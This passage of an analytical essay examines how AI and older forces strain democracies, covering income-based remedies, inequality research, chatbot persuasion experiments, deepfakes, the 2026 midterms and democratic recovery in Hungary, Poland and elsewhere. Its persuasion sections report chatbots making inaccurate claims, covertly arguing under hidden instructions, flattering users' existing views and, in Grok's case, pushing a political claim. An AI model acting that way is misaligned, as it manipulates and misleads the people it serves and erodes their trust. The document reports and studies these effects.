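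Broad ownership of capital sounds more promising, since owners ordinarily have rights, but much depends on what they own. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, during a budget shortfall, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) because the state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the payments. Residents had no shares to sell or directors to dismiss, but they could vote. The cut's unpopularity helped elect a governor in 2018 who had promised to pay the full amount, but in 2019 the legislature approved roughly half of it.

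Citizens who owned voting shares in AI companies directly would have a little more power, because they could vote to replace a board or reject a merger. But one shareholder among 50 million has no practical influence, so they would need an association to coordinate their votes, as workers need a union. Shareholders who are short of money may also sell their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group soon controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would keep ownership broad, but shareholders could then use only their votes to influence a company.

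To provide public computing capacity, governments would build data centres and let citizens, universities and small firms use them. This would reduce users' dependence on a few companies, but it resembles nationalising oil. Andersen and Ross's results suggest that the danger is greatest when oil money goes straight to rulers, and a state that sold AI services from its own data centres would receive money the same way. Independent universities, cities or cooperatives could own the data centres instead, so that no single official could cut everyone off.

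An openly released model running on a person's own computer is harder still to take away. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that even these models depend on a concentrated supply chain for chips and data centres. Access to strong AI might also help a million people organise a protest or find a good lawyer. That is valuable, but it doesn't give them something the government needs, because a government loses nothing when one of them switches the computer off.

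Constitutional entitlements would make an income a legal right that is harder to remove than an ordinary benefit, and a clear breach would give people a shared reason to protest. But the right would still depend on judges to enforce it and on rulers to respect their judgments. Fidesz could have amended a right to an income as easily as it changed Hungary's rules for appointing judges. From the residents' point of view, Alaska's constitution protected the wrong thing. A better-drafted clause would have made them more secure, but it would not have given them anything to withhold.

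A constitution could instead give citizens the power to withhold consent. For example, the government's authority to spend revenue from AI might expire every two years unless voters or their representatives renewed it. Parliaments similarly gained much of their early strength by granting kings money for limited periods. The rule would make the government depend on citizens' consent when it no longer needed them economically. But it would fail if a government kept spending after its authority expired and its systems kept making the payments.

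Human officials would therefore need to remain at the points where a government uses force or spends money. If an arrest or a large payment required the agreement of a person who could refuse, the government would still need people, at least for those actions. This reason to reserve some roles for humans is separate from Hartzog and Silbey's concern about expertise. Kulveit and colleagues support human oversight of critical decisions but see such rules mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule slows a government down or adds to its spending, the stronger the temptation to evade it, and a country that kept its officials might fall behind one that replaced them.

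Drago and Laine put more weight on which kinds of AI are developed. They want developers to favour AI that makes workers more capable over AI that replaces them, and to spread control of it widely. Their programme would preserve bargaining power by keeping workers' labour valuable. American payroll data offer modest support for it, since employment has held up where AI complements people's work. But a tool that supports a worker this year may do the whole job a few years later, and employers will choose whichever is cheaper unless something stops them.

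Any of these remedies would have to pass a legislature that companies also lobby, so timing matters. Workers still earn most of the national income in a country like the United States, and employers still hire them for nearly everything. They can press for voting shares or a power to refuse spending while a strike would still be costly. If they wait until labour's share of income has fallen to 30 per cent, they will have lost much of the leverage they need to win these powers.

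## How much of the strain comes from AI

Supporters of repair argue that democracies weakened mainly for political and economic reasons, and the timing supports their argument. Hungary had been backsliding for twelve years and Poland for seven when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbots and AI agents therefore could not have started the decline, though they may be making it worse. Older software, such as the systems that rank social media posts, may have contributed to it.

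It is hard to measure how much AI has worsened the strain on democratic institutions. Research on the older causes compares whole countries over decades, while research on AI mostly compares individuals' opinions before and after a short conversation. Nobody can yet put these results on a common scale, so any figure for AI's share of the strain would be a guess.

### Inequality

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, compared democracies that erode with those that do not. They counted a country as eroding when its elected leaders weakened the checks imposed by courts and legislatures as well as those imposed by voters, journalists and civil society. By this definition, 22 countries had 23 periods of erosion between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average.

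The study measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. The predicted chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year was 4 per cent for Sweden (Gini 26.4), 8.4 per cent for the United States (38.4) and 31 per cent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. In the simplest version of the model, each extra Gini point raises the odds of erosion by about 7 per cent, so the 12-point difference between Sweden and the United States slightly more than doubles them.

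The link held up in more than 100 statistical models. It also appeared when Rau and Stokes measured inequality by wealth instead of income, and when they tracked changes in inequality within each country over time. National income was a weaker predictor, and a long history of democracy did not visibly protect countries.

None of this proves that inequality causes erosion. The data cover 1,922 country-years but only 23 periods of erosion, which is a small number to learn from. Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that erosion caused the inequality, and incomes became more equal in Bolivia and Ecuador while Evo Morales and Rafael Correa were weakening democracy there. They say more research is needed on how inequality leads to erosion. One likely route is polarization, meaning how strongly supporters of one party dislike those of another, but inequality still predicts erosion after controlling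 for polarization. Even at the American level of inequality, though, the model predicts no erosion in more than nine years out of ten.

Rau and Stokes also found that, with inequality and national income held constant, the odds of erosion rose by about 20 per cent a year. They interpret this as leaders learning from one another, but any other influence that grew steadily over the same period could produce a similar trend. Social media grew in this way and may account for part of the rise. Generative AI cannot, because the data stop in 2020.

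### Leaders who entrench themselves

Larry Bartels (2023) gives the public much less of the blame. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top*, he argues that democracy in Hungary and Poland eroded because conventional conservative parties won office and then seized the chance to entrench themselves, not because voters wanted authoritarian rule. His evidence includes a major survey of European public opinion from 2002 to 2019. If citizens had turned against democracy, their answers should have shown growing distrust of politicians or dissatisfaction with how democracy worked. Instead, Bartels found that Europeans did not think their democracy was in crisis.

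Hungary and Poland also don't fit the inequality explanation well, since both have fairly equal incomes by world standards. The two accounts are compatible, though. Inequality may make a country more likely to elect someone willing to attack the courts, but that person still has to choose to do it and have enough seats in parliament. Bartels's evidence also has a gap, because average opinion can stay level while a small group of voters decides an election.

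Most experiments on AI and voters' opinions test whether chatbots can change people's minds. If Bartels is right, this may be the wrong focus, because backsliding would depend more on whether AI helps a government that has already won, for example by monitoring its opponents.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive set-up moved people 9.4 points further than a conversation in which the AI didn't try to persuade them. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions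 would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many checkable claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which has worried many people since Cambridge Analytica, added less than a point. Adding a second program that picked the most persuasive replies raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, as high as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so the leading companies cannot keep this ability to themselves.

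More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but for a later version of GPT-4o the figure was 62 per cent when its instructions stressed facts and 78 per cent when they did not. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect of producing so many claims.

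*Nature* published a companion study by Lin and colleagues, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, at the same time. It tested chatbots that argued for real candidates in three national elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the effects on people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate:

| Election | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate, on a 100-point scale |
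|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | about 2,300 | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, 1.5 among likely Harris voters |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Even so, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is under one percentage point. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

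Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since compared AI with people who persuade for a living, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had practised against it, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people rarely noticed the difference.

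Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month, and in Lin and colleagues' American experiment about a third did. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people 5 to 10 months after they had talked with AI or a human expert. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect was no longer detectable.

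Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its own side without changing anyone's mind, and most persuasion research would not detect this. Signing a petition takes far less effort than voting, though, so an equally large effect on turnout is unlikely.

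### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with an AI. Outside a study, people mostly ask chatbots about other things and can stop when they get bored. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion under those conditions. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it before assigning 3,160 of them to groups.

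For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

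Part of this tenfold gap arises because four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more openings. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068. The remaining gap is about fivefold and probably reflects weaker arguments and the passage of time. The chatbot typically used 54 words on basic income in the hidden version and 212 in the open conversation, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

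People exposed to the hidden persuasion also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would risk losing more users and be easier for outside auditors to catch.

This is the best evidence so far on everyday use, but it covers one method and one issue. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and they did not retrain the models to be more persuasive or feed them biased sources. A determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot. Other conditions made persuasion easier, since few people have strong views on basic income and the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

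### Similar essays and firmer opinions

Someone has to choose which side a persuasive chatbot argues for. AI can also affect public debate without anyone intending it, by making people's arguments more alike or by agreeing too readily with what they already think.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) is the clearest test of narrowed expression. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model resembled one another more in wording and content. The basic model had no such effect, which supports the claim by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that current alignment methods cause the narrowing. The similarity came from the text the model supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

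Writing with a model can influence people's beliefs, although similar essays alone do not prove that people hold similar beliefs. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. If millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, the effect could add up, though nobody has measured it on that scale.

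Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. After talking with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and judged it to be unbiased, so competition for users may reward companies for building it. The conversations were brief, however, and partisan newspapers and like-minded friends have long given people the same reassurance.

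Narrowing makes people's arguments more alike, while flattery pushes opponents further apart. The two effects might partly cancel out, or they might leave a debate with fewer positions that people hold more stubbornly. Long-term studies of real users could show which happens, but the experiments so far have lasted only one or a few sittings.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

An unusually large number of countries held national elections in 2024, and the main fear beforehand was deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened. In one case, in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The authorities traced the calls to a political consultant, and Biden won the primary easily.

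*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reviewed known cases from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a photograph or hiring an actor. The review relied on cases that journalists had collected, so it would have missed fake recordings that circulated only in private messages. Its findings still count against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm elections in 2024.

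### The 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, attention had shifted to chatbots as a source of information. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Ten per cent of American adults is more than 25 million people, though AP-NORC describes both groups as few.

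Asking chatbots about elections looks much rarer in usage records than in the poll. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the last week of September, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01 per cent. The poll and the records can both be right, because someone who asks a chatbot about an election once or twice may ask it hundreds of other questions that month. The poll also counted people who only planned to ask.

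A chatbot can do harm by being wrong about how to vote. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the website.

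In the AP-NORC poll, 12 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each asked one question like those in the test, about 1.7 per cent of adults would get a bad answer. Many would notice the mistake or check with an election office. Nobody has measured how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong place because of a bad answer, but those who did would lose their vote even if nobody had tried to persuade them.

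AI companies and their investors also spent money on the campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. The spending seems to have had little effect on the results. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that groups favouring AI safety did well, and that AI as an issue did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The spending could still do harm, because a legislator who fears a well-funded challenger may change position long before an election.

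### Covert campaigns

Governments can also use AI to influence foreign publics in secret. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian group ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. It also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents, and some of its claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian group invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under their names, but the group's AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

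In both cases the material spread furthest when it passed through an institution that readers might trust, such as a research centre or a news outlet. AI reduced the work of writing, but the groups still needed somewhere credible to publish. But OpenAI can report only what it catches on its own service, so it would not see a group that ran a downloaded model on the group's own computers.

Future operations might manufacture that credibility. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, January 2026) describes large groups of AI-run personas that keep consistent identities, remember past conversations and coordinate with one another. They could behave like ordinary members of an online community for months, then make a fringe opinion look like the general view. This could work even if no single message was very persuasive, because people take cues from what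 others seem to think. The article is a warning about what current technology makes possible and does not document a swarm that changed an election.

### From the laboratory to the ballot box

Suppose a campaign persuades 2 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot, and each conversation raises support for its candidate by 10 points. After a month, about a third of that gain is left. Across the whole electorate, the gain is then 0.02 × 3.3, or about 0.07 points, which is roughly 700 votes per million. If the other side does the same, most of the gain disappears.

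This assumes that a point on an attitude scale corresponds to a percentage point of the vote, which need not be true. Someone whose opinion of a candidate rises from 10 to 20 out of 100 will still vote for the opponent. Where many people are undecided, a small change of opinion can change many votes, as in Velez and colleagues' question about a $1,500 payment. The people most likely to discuss politics with a chatbot also tend to be politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

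Seven hundred votes per million would rarely change a result but could decide a very close one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million.

### What election results leave out

Harms that affect every party's supporters equally do not show up in election results. If all voters found it harder to learn what their government had done, the same party might win by the same margin, but voters would be judging the government's record less accurately.

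Politicians can also exploit the mere existence of fakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true written report of a scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond. This did not work when the scandal was on video. The experiments predate the most realistic AI video, so footage may protect the public less in future.

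Past results also cannot rule out the risk that the people who control chatbots could use them to push political claims. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The episode was so clumsy that users noticed at once, but it showed how quickly a chatbot can start pushing a political claim on many people.

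Elections are also only one way citizens and institutions deal with each other. Even in a year when deepfakes change no votes, appeals that take little effort to write with AI can overload an agency, and citizens can lose bargaining power.

In the table below, "creates" means that the stressor would hardly exist without AI, and "amplifies" means that AI worsens a stressor that already existed. The evidence column covers evidence of harm to democratic institutions, which is often weaker than the evidence that the effect exists.

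| Stressor | Main cause | Strength of evidence | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic inequality | Economic change and policy | Strong correlation with erosion across countries; causal route unsettled | May amplify it if a few owners take most of the gains |
| Leaders who entrench themselves | Governing parties that use their power to disable checks | Strong in cases such as Hungary and Poland | Could amplify it through surveillance and automated administration |
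| Polarization | Party conflict, partly fed by inequality | Strong correlation with erosion | May amplify it through flattery |
| Persuasion by chatbots | Campaigns, or companies that control the models | Strong for short-term opinion change in experiments; weak in ordinary use | Creates a cheap form of one-to-one persuasion |
| Narrowed expression | Many people writing with similarly trained models | Moderate for essays; no direct evidence for institutions | Creates it |
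| Flattery of existing views | Training and competition that reward agreement | Moderate for opinions after a short conversation; long-term effect unknown | Amplifies an older habit of seeking agreement |
| Deepfakes and covert campaigns | Political operatives and foreign governments | Many documented cases; little sign so far of changed results | Amplifies them by cutting costs |
| Wrong answers about voting | Outdated or unreliable chatbot answers | Strong that errors occur; effect on turnout unmeasured | Creates a new source of error |
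| Industry money in campaigns | Weak limits on political spending | Weak for the 2026 results; influence on legislators is harder to see | Amplifies it by enriching companies with a stake in the rules |

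## Whether restored democracies last

In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won enough seats to amend the constitution and began to reverse what Orbán's party, Fidesz, had done. Supporters of repair want this to be possible wherever an elected leader has disabled the courts. Their case is much stronger if the repaired institutions survive, but researchers disagree about how often that happens.

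### How often democracies recover

The optimistic evidence comes from V-Dem. Nord and colleagues looked for countries whose score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell by at least 0.10 and then, within five years of the fall ending, began a rise of at least 0.10. They chose five years because most countries hold an election in that time. A country counts as restored if its score after the rise is within 0.10 of its score before the fall.

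By this test, 48 per cent of the declines that had ended by 2022 turned into recoveries. The share was 42 per cent before 1994 and 70 per cent (32 of 46) since then. The published version of the study, whose abstract Jezebel's *Study* quotes, gives slightly higher figures, 52 per cent overall and 73 per cent for the last 30 years. Another 40 declines were still under way in 2022, and if none of them turned around, the share since 1994 would drop from 70 to 37 per cent.

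On average, the decline lasted 2.9 years, the score stayed low for another 2.4 years, and the recovery took 3.7 years. Recoveries that start late seem to be much rarer. V-Dem's 2025 brief finds no democracy that broke down and regained its earlier level after declining for more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary would be an exception if it recovered fully.

### How long recoveries last

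Bianchi and colleagues studied countries that had lost democracy and then regained it. A recovery passed their test if the country's democracy score fell by no more than 0.05 over the following five years. About 82 per cent of recoveries before 1994 passed. Only 10.5 per cent have passed since then, those of Mali and Malawi, and both countries had stopped being democracies again by the sixth year.

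These percentages come from very few cases. The article's accepted manuscript gives 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, but its percentages match 9 of 11 and 2 of 19. It notes that five of the 21 ended in 2022, too recently to judge whether they will last. Without those five, 2 of 16 lasted, or 12.5 per cent. If all five last, the share would be 7 of 21, or a third. On any of these counts, most recent recoveries failed the test, but the exact share is less certain than "nearly 90 per cent" suggests.

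Three other studies measure different outcomes. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) examine what happened to leaders who eroded democracy. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) count how many countries regained their original quality of democracy. In *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, Kaufman (2025) compares scores before the decline with scores in 2024, using V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers the rule of law and checks on the executive as well as the quality of elections.

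| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | 46 declines since 1994, in democracies and autocracies | The score rises substantially, starting within five years | 32 |
| Corrales and Stokes | 27 periods of erosion since 1999 | The leader goes, and the successor stops or reverses the decline | 15 |
| Kaufman | 13 countries whose illiberal leaders have left office | The 2024 score matches or beats the earlier one | 4 |
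| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries that backslid since 1990 | The country regains its original quality and keeps it for five years | 1 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 19 or 21 countries that lost and regained democracy since 1994 | The score falls by no more than 0.05 in five years | 2 |

These data show how hard it is to repair a democracy after an elected leader has damaged it. They concern politics in general rather than AI, and most of the episodes ended before people had chatbots.

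Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.60 to 0.40, recovers to 0.62 and then settles at 0.56. Nord and colleagues would record a U-turn, and the final score is within 0.10 of where the country began. Bianchi and colleagues would record a failure because the score fell by 0.06 after the recovery ended, even though it stayed above 0.5, their dividing line between democracies and other regimes.

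Failures like this one could be fairly common. Under one of Nord and colleagues' rules, a recovery ends when the score drops by 0.03 or more the next year. When that rule applies, the five-year test starts from a high point, and the first year's drop is already more than half of the loss the test permits.

Whether a restored democracy counts as having lasted also depends on where researchers draw the line, and Malawi, with its weak scores and strong courts, is hard to place on either side. Its recovery ended in 2013, and Bianchi and colleagues stop counting it as a democracy in the sixth year, 2019. But in February 2020 Malawi's judges annulled the 2019 presidential election, and the opposition won the rerun. *Why Malawi's Democracy Endures* (2024) credits the courts and civil society with blocking presidents who tried to gather power and extend their terms.

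Researchers also disagree about individual countries. Somer and McCoy list four that have regained their original quality of democracy, but count only Sri Lanka's recovery as lasting because the other three, including Poland, recovered too recently. Bianchi and colleagues instead use Sri Lanka to show how repair fails. In Kaufman's table, Poland scored 0.82 before the decline, 0.44 when Law and Justice lost power and 0.62 in 2024, so it had recovered only about half of the loss.

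The 90 per cent figure does not cover Poland or Brazil. Bianchi and colleagues leave them off their list of U-turns because democracy did not break down in either country. The comparison with the years before 1994 is also less straightforward than it looks, because the earlier U-turns include Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, which recovered after German occupation ended. These countries did not have to win back their courts from a party that millions of their own citizens still supported.

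### Judges and laws left behind

Poland has had this problem since Law and Justice lost power in 2023. The party's appointees still controlled the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the new government's media and judicial reforms. In February 2025 the tribunal's president announced a criminal investigation into the governing coalition for a "systemic coup d'état". President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, vetoed several reforms. Voters could have ended the vetoes in the 2025 presidential election, but they narrowly chose Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice also backed.

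The ordinary courts are harder still. Thousands of Polish judges have taken up their posts since 2018 under appointment rules of doubtful legality. Carothers and Carrier (2025), in *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding*, list the options under debate:

- remove the judges
- cancel their past rulings
- review each of them individually
- make them compete for their posts again
- leave them in place

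Every option has drawbacks. Cancelling rulings could reopen the divorce or inheritance case of someone who had no say in the judge's appointment, and reviewing thousands of people fairly would take years.

Brazil had less to undo than Poland because President Jair Bolsonaro, who constantly attacked the courts and the press between 2019 and 2022, changed few of the laws that protected them. He did appoint many military officers to government posts, but President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva could dismiss many of them. Brazil's score fell to 0.54 but had returned to its earlier level of 0.71 by 2024. The electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup. The country remains deeply divided, and Kaufman considers its system vulnerable to recapture. Still, the contrast with Poland suggests that damage lasts longer when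 a government has written it into law and filled the courts with its supporters.

### Winners who keep the powers

A new government may also find its predecessor's powers useful. Hakainde Hichilema, whom Zambia's previous government had jailed on a treason charge, won the presidency in 2021 promising to restore democracy. His government let banned broadcasters back on air, repealed the law against defaming the president and passed a law on access to public documents. But it kept the Public Order Act of 1955 and used it to restrict opposition meetings. It also kept the Cyber Security and Cyber Crimes Act of 2021, under which police arrested critics for online posts. In late 2024 Hichilema dismissed three Constitutional Court judges.

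Sri Lanka had a similar experience. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, which Mahinda Rajapaksa had expanded over the previous ten years. Many officials loyal to Rajapaksa stayed in place and obstructed reform. In 2018 Sirisena tried to dismiss the prime minister and give the job to Rajapaksa. He failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the next year.

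Bianchi and colleagues explain this more by incentives than by character. Coalitions against an autocrat often include politicians who mainly want office, and once in power they gain little by giving up powers that are useful to them. In Zambia the temptation to keep such powers grew as the economy struggled and criticism increased. Leaders are more likely to surrender them when keeping them is politically risky, for example because civil society groups stay independent instead of taking jobs in the new government.

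### A less helpful world

Bianchi and colleagues also think conditions abroad have worsened for recovering democracies. Western governments spend less on supporting democracy and criticise abuses less, partly because they fear pushing countries towards China or Russia. Voters have also grown more tolerant of strong rule. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele has jailed about 2 per cent of the population under a state of emergency, and his approval rating has stayed above 80 per cent.

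This explanation fits recent years better than the whole period since 1994. Bianchi and colleagues cite an estimate that democracy aid still exceeded $10 billion a year in 2015. A third of the U-turns that began after 1993 had ended by 2010, so their first five years were over by 2015, before most of the retreat. Outside pressure can still work. The European Union withheld money from Poland over the rule of law, and Carothers and Carrier credit this with encouraging reform.

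### Slow repair and fast repair

A government that follows every rule may spend its whole term fighting officials its predecessor appointed. Democratic recovery takes 3.7 years on average, about one parliamentary term, and voters who see few results may return the old party to power. Breaking rules can speed up the work, but it weakens the rule of law that the government came to restore and gives the next government an excuse to do the same.

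In Poland, Donald Tusk's government has mostly tried to reform the courts through new laws, and has run into vetoes. It moved faster on public broadcasting, which had become a mouthpiece for Law and Justice, and dismissed the managers almost at once. When the Constitutional Tribunal objected, the government put the companies into liquidation under commercial law and rebuilt them. The propaganda for Law and Justice ended quickly. But even the Stefan Batory Foundation, which was helping to draft judicial reforms, criticised the method as legally doubtful, and observers think the new coverage leans towards Tusk.

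Magyar has more freedom. His constitutional majority and high public trust have let the government reshape the state quickly, according to *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW. In June 2026 parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, which in practice bars Orbán from returning (OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026)). Another amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, who first resisted it and then signed it on 18 July. Orbán spoke of "tyranny", according to Pester Lloyd's *Sulyok unterzeichnet seine eigene Absetzung* (2026).

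People who want Hungarian democracy restored are also uneasy. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the removal of Sulyok and of Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court, "perilous but necessary". *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) finds broad public support for reversing Orbán's changes but reports that analysts warn of a backlash.

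Hungary doesn't quite fit the choice between obeying rules and breaking them, because its constitution lets any party with two-thirds of the seats rewrite the rules, as Fidesz did. A better test of whether a measure is repair or a new capture is whether it also limits the people who passed it. The eight-year limit will apply to Magyar, whereas removing a president by itself only opens a post for the winners to fill. Magyar's government could show more restraint by making the constitution harder to amend once its own changes are complete, although Fidesz would then have good reason to complain that its opponents had changed the rules and then made it harder for anyone else to do so.

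### Rules that outlast a government

None of these studies tests whether a particular constitutional rule makes recoveries last, so lessons for design have to come from individual cases.

Zambia's experience is an argument for putting expiry dates on repressive laws, because Hichilema kept such laws by not repealing them. If these powers lapsed six months after every general election, a new president who wanted them would have to ask parliament for them in public. The same rule could cover surveillance systems that a new government inherits. However, expiry dates are a weak safeguard when the legislature is compliant. El Salvador's state of emergency lasts only 30 days, but its assembly has renewed it every month since 2022. South Africa's constitution has a stronger safeguard, since a simple majority can extend an emergency only once and any further extension needs 60 per cent of the National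 Assembly.

Appointment rules can stop one government from choosing most of a court. In 2024 Germany wrote the structure of its Federal Constitutional Court into the constitution, including its 16 judges and their 12-year terms. If the terms are evenly staggered, four seats become vacant every three years. A government that filled all of them would choose five or six judges in a four-year term and need nearly seven years to choose nine, a majority. Law and Justice governed Poland for eight years, so staggered terms like these would have delayed its majority on the court but not prevented it. Requiring some opposition support for each nominee, as Hungary did before 2010, gives better protection but can leave seats empty when the parties can't agree.

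Changing Germany's new rules takes a two-thirds majority. That would have been an obstacle for Law and Justice but not for Fidesz, which had such a majority. Requiring a second vote after an election would help to protect the rules from a party with that many seats.

Voters also need to be able to tell harmless changes from dangerous ones. In 2010 Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. Most extended rights, but a few opened the way to filling the courts with loyalists. Supporters of democracy split over the package, according to Somer and McCoy, and some voted yes under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Separate votes would have let them accept the new rights and reject the changes to the courts.

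Protections such as staggered terms and high thresholds slow a government that wants to capture a court, but once it has succeeded, they slow its successor just as much. A captured court with German terms would take nearly seven years to change by ordinary appointments. A country that waits until a court has been captured may therefore need a one-off exception, such as a review of individual judges by a body that the new government does not control. Fair rules are much easier to agree on beforehand, while no party knows whether it will be in government or in opposition when the rules matter.

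## Whether institutions can be redesigned in time

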